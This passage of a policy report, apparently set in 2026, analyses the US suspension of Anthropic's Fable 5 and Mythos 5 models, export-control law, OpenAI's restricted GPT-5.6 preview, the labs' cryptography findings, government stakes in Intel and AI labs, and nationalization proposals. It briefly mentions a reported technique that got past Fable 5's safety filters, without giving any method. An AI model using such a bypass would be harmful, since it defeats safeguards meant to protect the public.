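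Anthropic had an interest in this result, but it also had outside support. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, and CAISI, part of the department that issued the order, agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong. CAISI was judging the safeguards in general, so its view doesn't prove that the Amazon finding was harmless.

The report on Fable 5 also seems a weak reason for restricting Mythos 5. Vetted users of Mythos 5 already had the model with some safeguards lifted, so a way around Fable's filters gave them nothing new. Lutnick may have worried about foreign staff at the partner organisations, but a licence for those organisations would have dealt with that.

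### When a question to a model counts as an export

US export law normally concerns things that leave the country, but it also covers "deemed exports", in which a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States. The law treats the release as an export to that person's country, because they could take the knowledge home. For example, a company may need a licence for an American engineer to show a foreign colleague the controlled design of a jet engine, even if the drawings never leave the office.

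Lutnick's difficulty was that a Fable user never sees the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* distinguishes Anthropic employees who work directly with the weights, and who probably do receive controlled technology, from ordinary users, who only receive answers over the internet.

The law firm Mayer Brown cites advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 in which the Commerce Department's export bureau said that remote use of software in the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Companies relied on these opinions, which were still on the bureau's website in June. A pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the bureau power over remote access, and the firm sees the bill as a sign that the bureau lacks that power now.

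The department could reply that a model's answers can leak its abilities through distillation, which Anthropic has accused Chinese labs of using to copy its models. But the export rules already contain a similar case. Object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, falls outside the deemed-export rule, even though an engineer can, with enough work, partly reconstruct the source code from it. According to the Harvard essay, there is no reason to treat a model's answers more strictly. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested another theory, that an individual answer could itself be controlled technology if someone needed it to build a controlled item. Lutnick's letter restricted whole models and identified no such item.

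The Anthropic letter was an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it now needs a licence for certain sales. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department regularly sends these letters privately. American chip companies have received many of them about Chinese customers. The Anthropic letter was broader, because it covered every foreign national in the world. Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One concerns military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, which does not obviously include Britain or Canada. The other allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

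No court has decided whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Spencer Fane represented Legion, so the firm's criticism of the order comes from an interested party. Without a ruling, the department can still claim in a later case that it can control the use of a running model.

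### How access returned

On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the rule on Mythos 5. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 was back on sale the next day.

In the meantime, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new filter, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, so customers bore some of the burden of the settlement.

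Lutnick's letter of 30 June records three commitments by Anthropic: to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on standards for releases, and to report malicious activity. Anthropic's own list is longer and includes earlier access for designated government partners to important new models and their safeguards, staff to help the government's testers, and "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. Anthropic made these promises after a dispute in which the government spent nothing on its products.

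Lutnick reserved the right to bring the licence requirement back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The law firm Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, put twelve questions to Lutnick (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem before ordering it to act, and who could restore access. They also asked whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same ability, and whether the department had tested all of them against one standard. That last question matters most, because restricting one company does little for security if other companies offer models with the same ability.

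### OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6

On 25 June, while Fable 5 was still switched off, news broke that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit its next model to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) names the offices as the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release.

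OpenAI complied. It had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month, and on 26 June it opened a preview to around 20 companies. OpenAI said it had "shared" their names with the government, but Axios reported in *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) that the government had approved them. Approving customers would let the government decide who gets a commercial advantage. According to Holmberg's *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (2026), the White House cleared a general release after technical tests and talks with OpenAI's executives. The model went on sale on 9 July.

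The preview lasted 13 days, almost as long as Anthropic's suspension. But OpenAI lost much less, because it could plan the delay and never had to take a product away from customers who already depended on it. This is a good argument for early review. OpenAI still disliked the experience and wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default", as quoted in *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. The company said it had agreed because this was the surest way to a wide release within weeks.

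OpenAI called its decision voluntary, and no law compelled it, but the request would have been hard to refuse because the government had just removed a competitor's best models from the market in one evening. Google said on 21 July that it had also given the government a cyber model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, before release.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Cryptography uses mathematics to scramble information so that only someone with the right key can read it. It protects bank transfers, medical records and military messages. On 2 December the NSA disclosed that leading AI companies had made "recent discoveries that impact the security" of some systems now in use, according to Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*. The agency urged organisations to move to post-quantum cryptography, a newer set of methods designed to resist both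 quantum and ordinary computers.

Three days later OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly told the government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer post-quantum standards. They named no algorithm and are keeping their methods secret. Both plan to finish moving their own systems to the post-quantum standards in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended.

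Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery new and valid but saw no immediate danger, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*.

The reported request to pause came before most of this was public. According to The New York Times, the NSA asked both labs to suspend their cryptography research. HeadTopics reports a narrower request, that only small, tightly defined teams do such work, in close coordination with the agency. The two versions may describe the same request, since work outside those teams would have to stop. The NSA did not immediately answer questions from the news agency AFP. AFP's report in Khaleej Times, *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), concludes that the labs appear to be continuing their tests. In their statement,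 the labs defend testing as the best practice in cryptography, where a system earns trust by surviving repeated attempts to break it.

The labs also cited Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer. She objects to a slowdown because she expects adversaries to make the same discoveries anyway. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), she accepts careful disclosure but argues that no one can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs.

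Her argument is strong because replacing cryptography takes years. American and British officials want large organisations to finish by the start of 2031. A pause of a few months would protect them only if every other capable lab also paused, and Chinese labs would have no reason to do so. A pause could still give people more time to protect the most exposed systems if the two American labs are far ahead, but outsiders can't judge that while the methods are secret. The labs could probably get most of this benefit by restricting access to the findings, which they say they have already done.

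### The review of cryptography papers around 1980

The NSA has tried to restrain outside research before. In the 1970s university mathematicians began to publish on cryptography, which intelligence agencies had largely had to themselves. In 1977 an NSA employee warned an engineering society, in a private letter, that some of its meetings and publications might break arms-export rules. The agency's director, Bobby Inman, then looked for an arrangement that researchers would accept.

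The American Council on Education, an association of universities, convened a Public Cryptography Study Group that included mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's chief lawyer. In 1981 the group recommended that authors send papers on cryptography to the NSA before publication. The agency could propose changes and explain them, and an advisory committee could consider disagreements. Nobody had to submit a paper, and authors who did could ignore the advice. One member, the computer scientist George Davida, dissented because he thought even voluntary restraint would harm research.

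The December request, as newspapers describe it, went further than the study group's plan because the NSA asked labs to limit the research itself. The plan left researchers free to investigate whatever they liked and dealt only with finished papers. It was also public, so Davida could argue against it in print, whereas the public learned of the December request from unnamed sources.

In 1981 the NSA could claim to know more about codes than the academics whose papers it wanted to read, but in 2026 two private companies told the agency about weaknesses that Whitehouse called new. The agency therefore has more reason to want to be involved, and less expertise to offer in exchange. But the labs also have more to lose than a professor did, since they sell to the government and need its goodwill when they release a model.

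### Speed and secrecy against due process

Officials who believed the Amazon report had reason to act fast and to keep the details private. An attacker who learned of a working bypass could have used it the same evening, and an ordinary regulation takes months. Some critics thought Anthropic had invited the order. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, told his followers that a company that keeps describing its product as a weapon will eventually face a government that believes it (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

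The way the order ended weakens the argument for speed. Anthropic fixed the reported problem with a new filter in about two weeks. Officials could have asked for that filter while the model stayed on sale, or for a temporary limit, as they did with OpenAI before the end of the month. The suspension also set back security work by taking Mythos 5 away from organisations that were using it to find and repair flaws.

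Secrecy also made it impossible to rule out a grudge against Anthropic, which was already suing the Pentagon over the supply-chain-risk designation. Dean Ball, a former adviser in the Trump administration, said he could not tell whether the order was aimed at Anthropic or reflected extreme hawkishness about security. A published standard that applied to every lab would have resolved that doubt. In its statement on the order, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

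The case for secrecy is much stronger in cryptography. A flaw in Firefox can be repaired in days, but a weakness in the mathematics behind widely used encryption would expose records that adversaries are already collecting to decrypt later. The NSA and the labs are right to hide the method, but they don't need to hide who may ask for a pause, how long it can last and who reviews it, because those rules wouldn't help an attacker. An outside check also matters because the NSA would gain from a weakness it knew about and its targets did not.

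### The bills before Congress

The Commerce Department could improve on private letters without a new law. Mayer Brown suggests the department could identify the technical features that worry it and publish a control in a temporary category of its export list, so that every developer would know the threshold. But the control would still depend on the doubtful claim that using a model is an export. The Remote Access Security Act would settle that question in the department's favour.

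Three larger proposals would replace improvised orders with a regulator inside the Commerce Department, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would have the government evaluate frontier models, let it block dangerous ones, and let states keep stricter laws. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least strict and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, the kind of licensing that Trump ruled out in section 3 of his order.

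The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would go furthest. It would put government evaluators inside the labs, let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, and make developers liable for harm that their models' unintended actions cause to third parties. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

Both labs have asked for legislation. On the day Trump signed his order, OpenAI called for mandatory CAISI testing of the most powerful models before release. The Decoder suspects mixed motives, because large companies can afford such reviews more easily than small ones and the rules might shut cheap Chinese models out of the American market. That is a reason to watch how Congress sets the threshold, but a weaker objection to having a law, since the present arrangement also favours large labs, which have direct access to the White House.

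None of the bills had become law by early December, and any of them would need the signature of a president who wants AI companies to regulate themselves. Until Congress acts, Lutnick can send another letter on the same grounds as the 12 June letter.

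## Public shareholdings: from Intel to the proposals for OpenAI

In the summer of 2026 the US government directed Anthropic and OpenAI without owning shares in either. It has taken stakes in other companies, many of them suppliers of chips and minerals. In August 2025 it agreed to take 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel, and by December 2026 it had closed or announced deals for stakes in about 41 companies, none of them a frontier lab. But OpenAI has discussed giving the government some of its shares, Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to hold a 50% stake in the largest AI companies, and President Trump has said he might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic.

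### How Intel's grants became shares

Intel is the only US-based company that can make advanced chips. Factories in Taiwan make more than 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies*, and Nvidia depends on them for the chips it sells to AI labs. Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act in 2022 to bring some of this production to the United States. Under the act, the Biden administration awarded Intel up to $7.9 billion for factories and another $3.2 billion for Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the military.

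Intel had received about $2.2 billion by March 2025. That month Trump called the CHIPS Act "a horrible, horrible thing", and his administration held back the rest of the money while it renegotiated the terms. On 7 August he demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his business ties to China. The two men met four days later, and Trump has since said he suggested then that the United States should have 10% of Intel. The Commerce Department made the offer on 18 August, and Intel signed on 22 August.

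Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 22 August, a filing for investors, set out the terms. The government would pay $8.87 billion, all of it from the two awards, for up to 433.3 million shares, or $20.47 a share, which was below the market price. At the closing on 27 August, Intel received $5.7 billion and issued 274.6 million shares to the Commerce Department. It put the other 158.7 million into escrow, to be released as Intel receives its Secure Enclave payments. Kasanmascheff points out in *How Trump Used Chip Funding to Secure a U.S. Stake in Intel* that the 9.9% figure includes all the shares in escrow. Intel released only about 24 million of them in the first nine months of 2026, so the government does not yet hold the whole stake.

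The government also received a five-year warrant, which gives it the right to buy up to 240.5 million more Intel shares at $20 each. It can use the warrant only if Intel's stake in its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies, falls below 51%. An October estimate of the value of the government's stake implies a price of about $95 a share. At that price, the government could pay $4.8 billion for shares worth almost $23 billion, at the expense of Intel's other shareholders. The warrant therefore serves mainly to discourage Intel from selling its factories.

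The deal gives the government little formal control. The government has no seat on Intel's board and no right to inside information, and it must vote as the board recommends, except on matters such as Intel's relationship with the government. It also gave up control it had held as a grant-maker. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 27 August lists the conditions that the Commerce Department dropped, including construction milestones, a share of the projects' cash flow above certain levels, and workforce rules. Intel still may not spend the money on dividends or share buybacks, and limits remain on its expansion in some foreign countries. A letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), therefore goes a little too far in objecting that the money came with "no meaningful strings attached". But the government knew less about what its money would build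 after it became an owner than before.

### Pressure on Intel's board

Lutnick and Tan presented the agreement as friendly, but papers since unsealed in a shareholder lawsuit give a different account. *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* (Primack, 2026) reports that Intel's board materials record a Commerce Department lawyer warning the company's finance chief against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". The finance chief was also told to consider the benefits of "having a friend in this administration", including help with customers.

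Attack of the Fanboy's *Why did Intel give the US government a 10% stake?*, which summarises reporting by WIRED, adds that the lawyer accepted that the board could refuse but warned of consequences he could not predict. This account comes from Intel's notes, and Intel had reasons to record pressure. In court, however, Intel's lawyers argue the opposite, saying that some negotiation took place and that the deal made the remaining grants available at once.

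The government then seems to have helped Intel find customers. In Patterson and Mallaby's Council on Foreign Relations podcast, *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, Mallaby cites a New York Times report that Lutnick called technology leaders, including Elon Musk and Apple's Tim Cook, and asked them to consider Intel when they next needed chips. Intel's share price had quintupled by June 2026. Nobody can say how much of the rise came from Lutnick's calls, since demand for chips was also strong, but Intel far outperformed an index of other chipmakers.

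### Why the counts differ

The government publishes no complete list of its holdings. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes*, found them spread across at least four agencies. Think tanks compile their own counts, which differ because they include different things.

The Cato Institute, which opposes the policy, counts each company once, even if several agencies have made deals with it. It leaves out investments by the International Development Finance Corporation (DFC), a federal development bank that Congress has allowed to buy shares since 2018. It also leaves out stakes in a single project, such as the Pentagon's investment in a gallium project at an Alcoa refinery in Australia. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Washington's Growing Portfolio* counts deals instead, including the DFC's. A dash in the table means that the source did not give a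 figure.

| Source and date (2026) | Count | Money | What the figures cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS, February | – | $10 billion | Federal money committed in return for shares, most of it for Intel |
| Council on Foreign Relations, July | 30 deals | $26.7 billion | Announced deals for shares or similar rights, including the DFC's |
| Wall Street Journal, reprinted by Mint, October | 43 deals | About $30 billion | Announced deals for shares or warrants, including some by the DFC |
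| Cato Institute, December | 41 companies | – | Announced and closed deals, without the DFC's |

The sums also grew between February and July because the administration announced new deals, including stakes in nine quantum-computing companies. The largest, at $1 billion, is in IBM.

Of the 41 deals Cato lists, 15 have closed, four have partly closed and 22, including most of the quantum deals, have only been announced. The $30 billion therefore reflects planned investment more than money already spent.

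The stakes take several forms. A golden share is a special share that lets its holder veto some company decisions, often without any claim on the profits. The government obtained one in U.S. Steel in 2025 as a condition of the company's sale to Japan's Nippon Steel. The Pentagon bought $400 million of preferred stock in the rare-earth producer MP Materials and also received a warrant. It can convert the preferred stock into ordinary shares.

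Intel accounts for less than a third of the announced money but for most of the profit. The stake's market value reached $61 billion, then fell with the share price to about $41 billion in October. The profit is only on paper, and federal budget rules have almost no way to record it. The agreement barred the Commerce Department from selling for a year, until August 2026, and Mallaby doubts that it will sell. By contrast, the government lost roughly $10 billion on its General Motors shares after the 2008 financial crisis, according to OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025).

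### Whether Congress has to approve

Congress authorised the 2008 rescues in a law that also created a special inspector general to oversee the money. It has passed no such law for the government's current shareholdings. Roytburg reports that, of the agencies involved, only the DFC has clear legal authority to own shares, and Congress designed that authority for development projects abroad. Intel warned investors that a court, Congress or a later administration could find the deal unauthorised and void.

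Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, is making that argument in court. He sued Intel's directors and Lutnick in March 2026, and the Commerce Department moved the case from Delaware state court to federal court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Intel's Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026). Intel has asked the court to dismiss the suit.

Some members of Congress would rather provide the missing legal authority. According to Patterson, a House bill to renew the Defense Production Act would retroactively approve the existing deals. Section 1051 of the Senate's defence bill for fiscal year 2027 would give the Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital its own account and, until 2037, express power to buy stakes in suppliers of critical minerals, materials, chemicals and batteries, a list that does not include AI labs.

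Douglas Holtz-Eakin, a former director of the Congressional Budget Office, asked what happens when the Pentagon owns part of one supplier and a competitor offers a better price. He and a group of advocacy organisations want Congress to drop section 1051. The Senate Armed Services Committee, which wrote the bill, cites a "high possibility for distorting markets or corruption" in its own report as a reason for stricter ethics rules. Another part of the bill would require the Pentagon to give Congress the full terms of its past investments within 30 days, which would be useful even if section 1051 fails.

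### Proposals for the labs

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was discussing a government stake before most politicians were. In April 2026 OpenAI published a proposal for a public wealth fund that would give citizens a share in growth from AI. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* reports that OpenAI had talked with White House officials for over a year about donating 1 to 5% of the company. Moon's (2026) *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* cites a July Financial Times report that Altman wanted every leading AI company to give the government a 5% stake.

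Sanders wants to go much further with the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which he announced on 2 June. It would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. A public fund would hold the shares, vote them, appoint board members and pay dividends to citizens. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called this nationalization and warned of a "corporate-government fusion".

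Hours after Sacks's warning, Trump told reporters that the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and spoke of a "partnership" with the public. Asked about OpenAI and Anthropic in an October interview with TIME, he answered "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. In July, a person familiar with the matter had told Reuters that Anthropic had held no talks about government ownership.

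Anthropic has chosen a private version. In October it pledged 5% of its shares, subject to stockholder approval, to a benefit fund within the company, according to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*. The public might benefit from the fund, but voters would have no say in how it spends the money.

Trump's interest in Nvidia became public in November, when he told CNBC on the 23rd that he would have "loved" a stake but worried about legal problems such as accusations of insider trading. A day later he told the New York Post that it was "probably not too late", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns*. White House officials then told Semafor that people should take the idea seriously. The administration had not raised it with Nvidia, and it is unclear how a deal would work. Intel had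 grants that the government could convert into shares, but Nvidia has received no equivalent funding, as reported in The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake*.

| | Stake | How the government would get it | Where it stands in early December 2026 | Role of Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | 9.9%, plus a warrant | Unpaid grants | Closed in August 2025; a lawsuit is pending | Gave the money as grants, did not vote on the shares |
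| OpenAI's offer | 1 to 5%, and 5% from each competitor | Donation | Talks, no announced agreement | Would have to approve payments to citizens |
| Sanders's bill | 50% of the largest AI companies | Tax payable in shares | Not law | Must pass it |
| Nvidia | Not stated | Not stated | Remarks by Trump and his officials | Would have to provide money for a purchase |

OpenAI's offer to donate shares would cost the Treasury nothing, so the White House might accept them without a new law. But under the Constitution only Congress can appropriate public money, so a fund could not pay citizens from the proceeds until Congress passed a law. Cato says the administration began buying stakes one at a time after it realised that a formal sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund) would need Congress's approval.

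### What 5% of OpenAI is worth

OpenAI raised money in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Reportedly In Talks With UAE Funds For $30B Funding*. A 5 per cent stake would have been worth $42.6 billion at that valuation, or about $125 for each of roughly 340 million Americans. By October OpenAI was seeking new money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, which would make the same stake worth $70 billion.

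If OpenAI created new shares for the government, it would issue five for every 95 that exist. The company's assets would not change, so the holdings of its present shareholders would fall from $852 billion to $809.4 billion, and the government would hold the other $42.6 billion. OpenAI would receive no cash, though it could use some, because its own documents projected losses of $44 billion between 2023 and 2029. Funds from the United Arab Emirates, by contrast, have discussed paying as much as $10 billion in OpenAI's next funding round.

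Intel's revenues were falling when it gave the government shares, and it received $5.7 billion on the day the deal closed. If OpenAI gives its shares away, it presumably expects something other than money in return.

Mallaby's explanation is that a government stake would signal to investors that Washington is on OpenAI's side and will help it win contracts, which would make it easier to sell shares to the public. Lutnick's calls on Intel's behalf suggest that investors could reasonably expect such help. Altman may also prefer to give 5% voluntarily if the alternative is a law that takes 50%. He wants competitors to give the same share, which fits this reading because OpenAI would then not bear the cost alone. He may also sincerely want to share the gains, as he says, and he could have more than one of these motives.

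### Security policy or a share of the profits

The security argument for the Intel deal is that the United States would need another source of advanced chips if a war or blockade cut off Taiwan's factories, and Intel is the only domestic company that might become one. The stakes in mineral companies have a similar purpose. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How the Government Invests*, the administration increased them after China restricted exports of rare earths in 2025. It is less clear whether the government needed shares, since it could have paid Intel the grants and kept the conditions.

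This argument applies poorly to OpenAI, because the leading labs are already American, there are several of them, and investors are eager to finance them. A 5% stake would not make a model safer from theft or stop a lab from selling to an adversary. A government worried about those risks would have more use for a golden share, which could give it a veto over a foreign takeover. Altman's and Sanders's plans aim to distribute wealth, in case AI moves income from workers to the owners of machines. Sanders also argues that the labs trained their models on books, songs, code and conversations that the public wrote.

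Nvidia falls somewhere between the two. Its chips matter to national security, but the company has plenty of money and customers, and the government already has leverage over it through export licences. Nvidia also agreed to pay the government 15% of its revenue from H20 chips sold in China, and later 25% on the more powerful H200, according to Tom's Hardware's *Lawsuit alleges Trump strong-armed Intel*. Trump regularly points to the rise in Intel's share price, so profit is probably a large part of the appeal of public shareholdings.

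### The case for a public stake

Shares in a lab give the public a return even when the lab pays little tax. A company that loses money pays hardly any corporate income tax, even if its valuation is rising, but a government that owns shares gains from the higher valuation along with the other owners. The government receives money only when it sells its shares or the company pays dividends.

Hill and Menke, in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*, value a combined 5% stake in Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI at about $800 billion. If the government sold a tenth of the shares each year and their price rose by 10% a year, it would collect around $1.4 trillion over a decade. Hill and Menke support a national fund but consider this sum far too small, since Social Security alone will need another $2.6 trillion by 2032. They prefer a permanent fund like Norway's,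 which funds spending from its returns. The 10% growth rate they assume is the historical average of the American stock market, and AI shares could do much better or worse.

Some Democrats see the government's stakes as leverage. Doug Farrar, a former Federal Trade Commission official, said the government's holdings in the AI supply chain could help a future president "who wants to seriously regulate this industry", as quoted by the Cato Institute. This argument is weak for a 5% stake in a lab, because the other owners could outvote the government. The Commerce Department also made Anthropic switch off two models in one evening without owning any of the company. Sanders's proposed 50% stake, with board seats, would give the government real control.

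The argument from legitimacy is stronger. People who expect AI to cost them their jobs may accept it more readily if they own some of it. But they would have to trust whoever holds the shares, and a fund with published accounts, governed by its own law, would be easier to trust than the current collection of deals.

### Owner, regulator and customer

The main objection is that the government would have too many roles at once, as a shareholder in labs whose models it tests, whose sales it can restrict, and whose products it buys for the Pentagon. In CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute compares the government to a referee with a personal stake in the teams.

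If the Commerce Department, which holds the Intel shares, had also held 5% of OpenAI when it restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, a 1% rise in OpenAI's value would have added $426 million to the value of its stake. Outsiders would have found it as hard to rule out a financial motive as a grudge. But the White House asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 in the same month, so officials might also have acted against the government's own investment.

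If every leading lab gave the government the same 5% stake, as Altman proposes, the government would have less reason to favour one lab over another. It would still gain whenever the group did well, so Kalash's warning about a weaker regulator would still apply. It would also have a motive to disadvantage start-ups and developers of open-weight models, which would have given it no shares. Holtz-Eakin's question about military suppliers would also apply whenever the Pentagon compared a lab that the government partly owned with a cheaper newcomer.

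Supporters answer that the government can bind itself with passive terms, as it did at Intel, or put non-voting shares in a separate fund. CSIS thinks the Intel terms reduce the danger of undue influence for now. But the terms have not prevented close contact between the company and the government. Semafor's *Lip-Bu Tan sought US blessing for Intel's stock sale* (2026) reports that Tan called Lutnick, who approved, before announcing a $15 billion share sale in August 2026. Many chief executives would call their largest investor before such a sale, but few have an investor who also controls their export licences. A contract that denies the government information rights also does not stop a company from volunteering the information.

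Trump's own investments create another conflict of interest. Accounts in his name began buying Intel shares in March 2026, months after the government's purchase, and he holds tens of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia stock. The White House says that others manage his investments independently, and nobody has alleged insider trading in the Intel shares. DeHaven argues that the appearance of a conflict is harmful enough, whoever manages the accounts.

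A lab would also have to consider how customers abroad would react to a government stake. Intel, which earned 76% of its 2024 revenue outside the United States, warned investors that having the US government as a shareholder could subject it to new restrictions in other countries. A US stake in an AI lab would give foreign governments that already worry about depending on American models another reason to choose other models or fund a domestic lab, as India has done by taking a stake in the developer Sarvam.

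Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and DeHaven expects them to investigate the stakes. Democrats may not want to abolish them, however. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's former national security adviser, has called for a federally chartered investment fund, and other former Biden officials have made similar proposals. Such a fund could publish its holdings and answer to Congress, which would address the complaint about secrecy. To resolve the conflict of roles, it would have to be independent of the departments that regulate the labs and buy from them.

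## Proposals for a single state-led AI project, and the Genesis Mission

Minority shareholdings leave a lab's managers free to decide what it builds. Some writers and officials want the United States to go much further and gather its AI development into one national programme, as it did with the atomic bomb in the Manhattan Project. The closest the government has come is the Genesis Mission, a research programme that President Trump assigned to the Energy Department in November 2025 and compared to the Manhattan Project.

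### Aschenbrenner's "Project"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. In the chapter *IV. The Project* he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would run some form of project to build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. He presented this mainly as a forecast, but he also argued that the alternatives were worse. His case runs roughly as follows:

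1. Superintelligence would decide wars. It would probably make the entire American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, and a lead of a few months could settle a conflict.
2. A rival would race for it. He expected China to launch a formidable effort of its own.
3. The labs can't protect it. A start-up can't hold off a state's intelligence service, so China could simply copy the finished model.
4. No private person should command such a weapon. Courts, laws and elections limit what a government does with its arsenal, and nothing comparable limits a chief executive.

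He also argued that a single project could be safer. Competing labs may rush through the most dangerous stage to avoid falling behind, while a single project with a clear lead could use some of its lead time to make the system safe.

Aschenbrenner imagined a joint venture between the government, the labs and the big cloud companies, rather than the army employing researchers directly. The labs would agree to merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks), and Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. Companies would develop the civilian uses afterwards, as Boeing turned its work on bombers into the 707 airliner.

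The Boeing comparison doesn't fit AI very well. Boeing sold different aircraft to airlines and the air force, whereas a general-purpose model serves both kinds of customer with the same weights. The project would have to keep the whole model secret or release it with safeguards, as Anthropic did when it sold one model as both Fable and Mythos.

### From a congressional commission to the left

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024). At the top was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the commission defined as AI that matches or exceeds people at every mental task. Under the proposal, Congress would let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence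 secretary would give the industry's supplies a "DX rating", which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before all others.

The commission's programme had more to do with money and priority than with ownership, since it did not propose that the government buy or merge the labs. The journalist behind The Obsolete Newsletter called the evidence for a race "threadbare" on the day the commission published its report.

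Some of Aschenbrenner's forecast has come true. He expected a frightening demonstration, perhaps a model that could hack critical systems by itself, to alarm Washington around 2026 or 2027, and Mythos Preview largely had that effect. But Trump responded with a voluntary review of new models, and the labs have not merged.

Several technology executives also discussed nationalization in 2026. Alex Karp, who runs Palantir, warned that it would follow if AI companies destroyed white-collar jobs while refusing to help the military, as Futurism reported in March. OpenAI's Sam Altman said around then that building AGI might be better as a government project, though he thought this unlikely on the current course. By September Karp was arguing that the labs had begun asking for government involvement to escape lawsuits, for example over copyright, and to shore up their finances, according to Il Foglio's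 *Governments are no longer Big Tech's worst nightmare* (2026).

The left's case for nationalization is mostly about ownership. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs. He objects to an Anthropic proposal under which regulators would block a model only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. After readers mistook his column for a call to bail the companies out, he explained in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* that the owners should get nothing and that the government could use the Defense Production Act to take the companies.

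Also on the left, *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Nathan Sanders, 2026) proposes nationalizing the labs only if investors lose faith in them. That has not happened to Anthropic, whose share sale in November found plenty of buyers. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues for going beyond the half-ownership that Senator Sanders proposes. Jacobin also published *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* (2026), which treats AI as a tool for cheapening labour whoever owns it.

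Ackerman and Aschenbrenner agree that AI is too dangerous for private owners, but Ackerman also dislikes how deeply it is becoming embedded in the security agencies. His proposal to confiscate the labs under the Defense Production Act conflicts with that concern, because the president exercises the Act's powers and confiscation would give the labs to the same executive branch that runs those agencies.

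### A decisive lead and a racing rival

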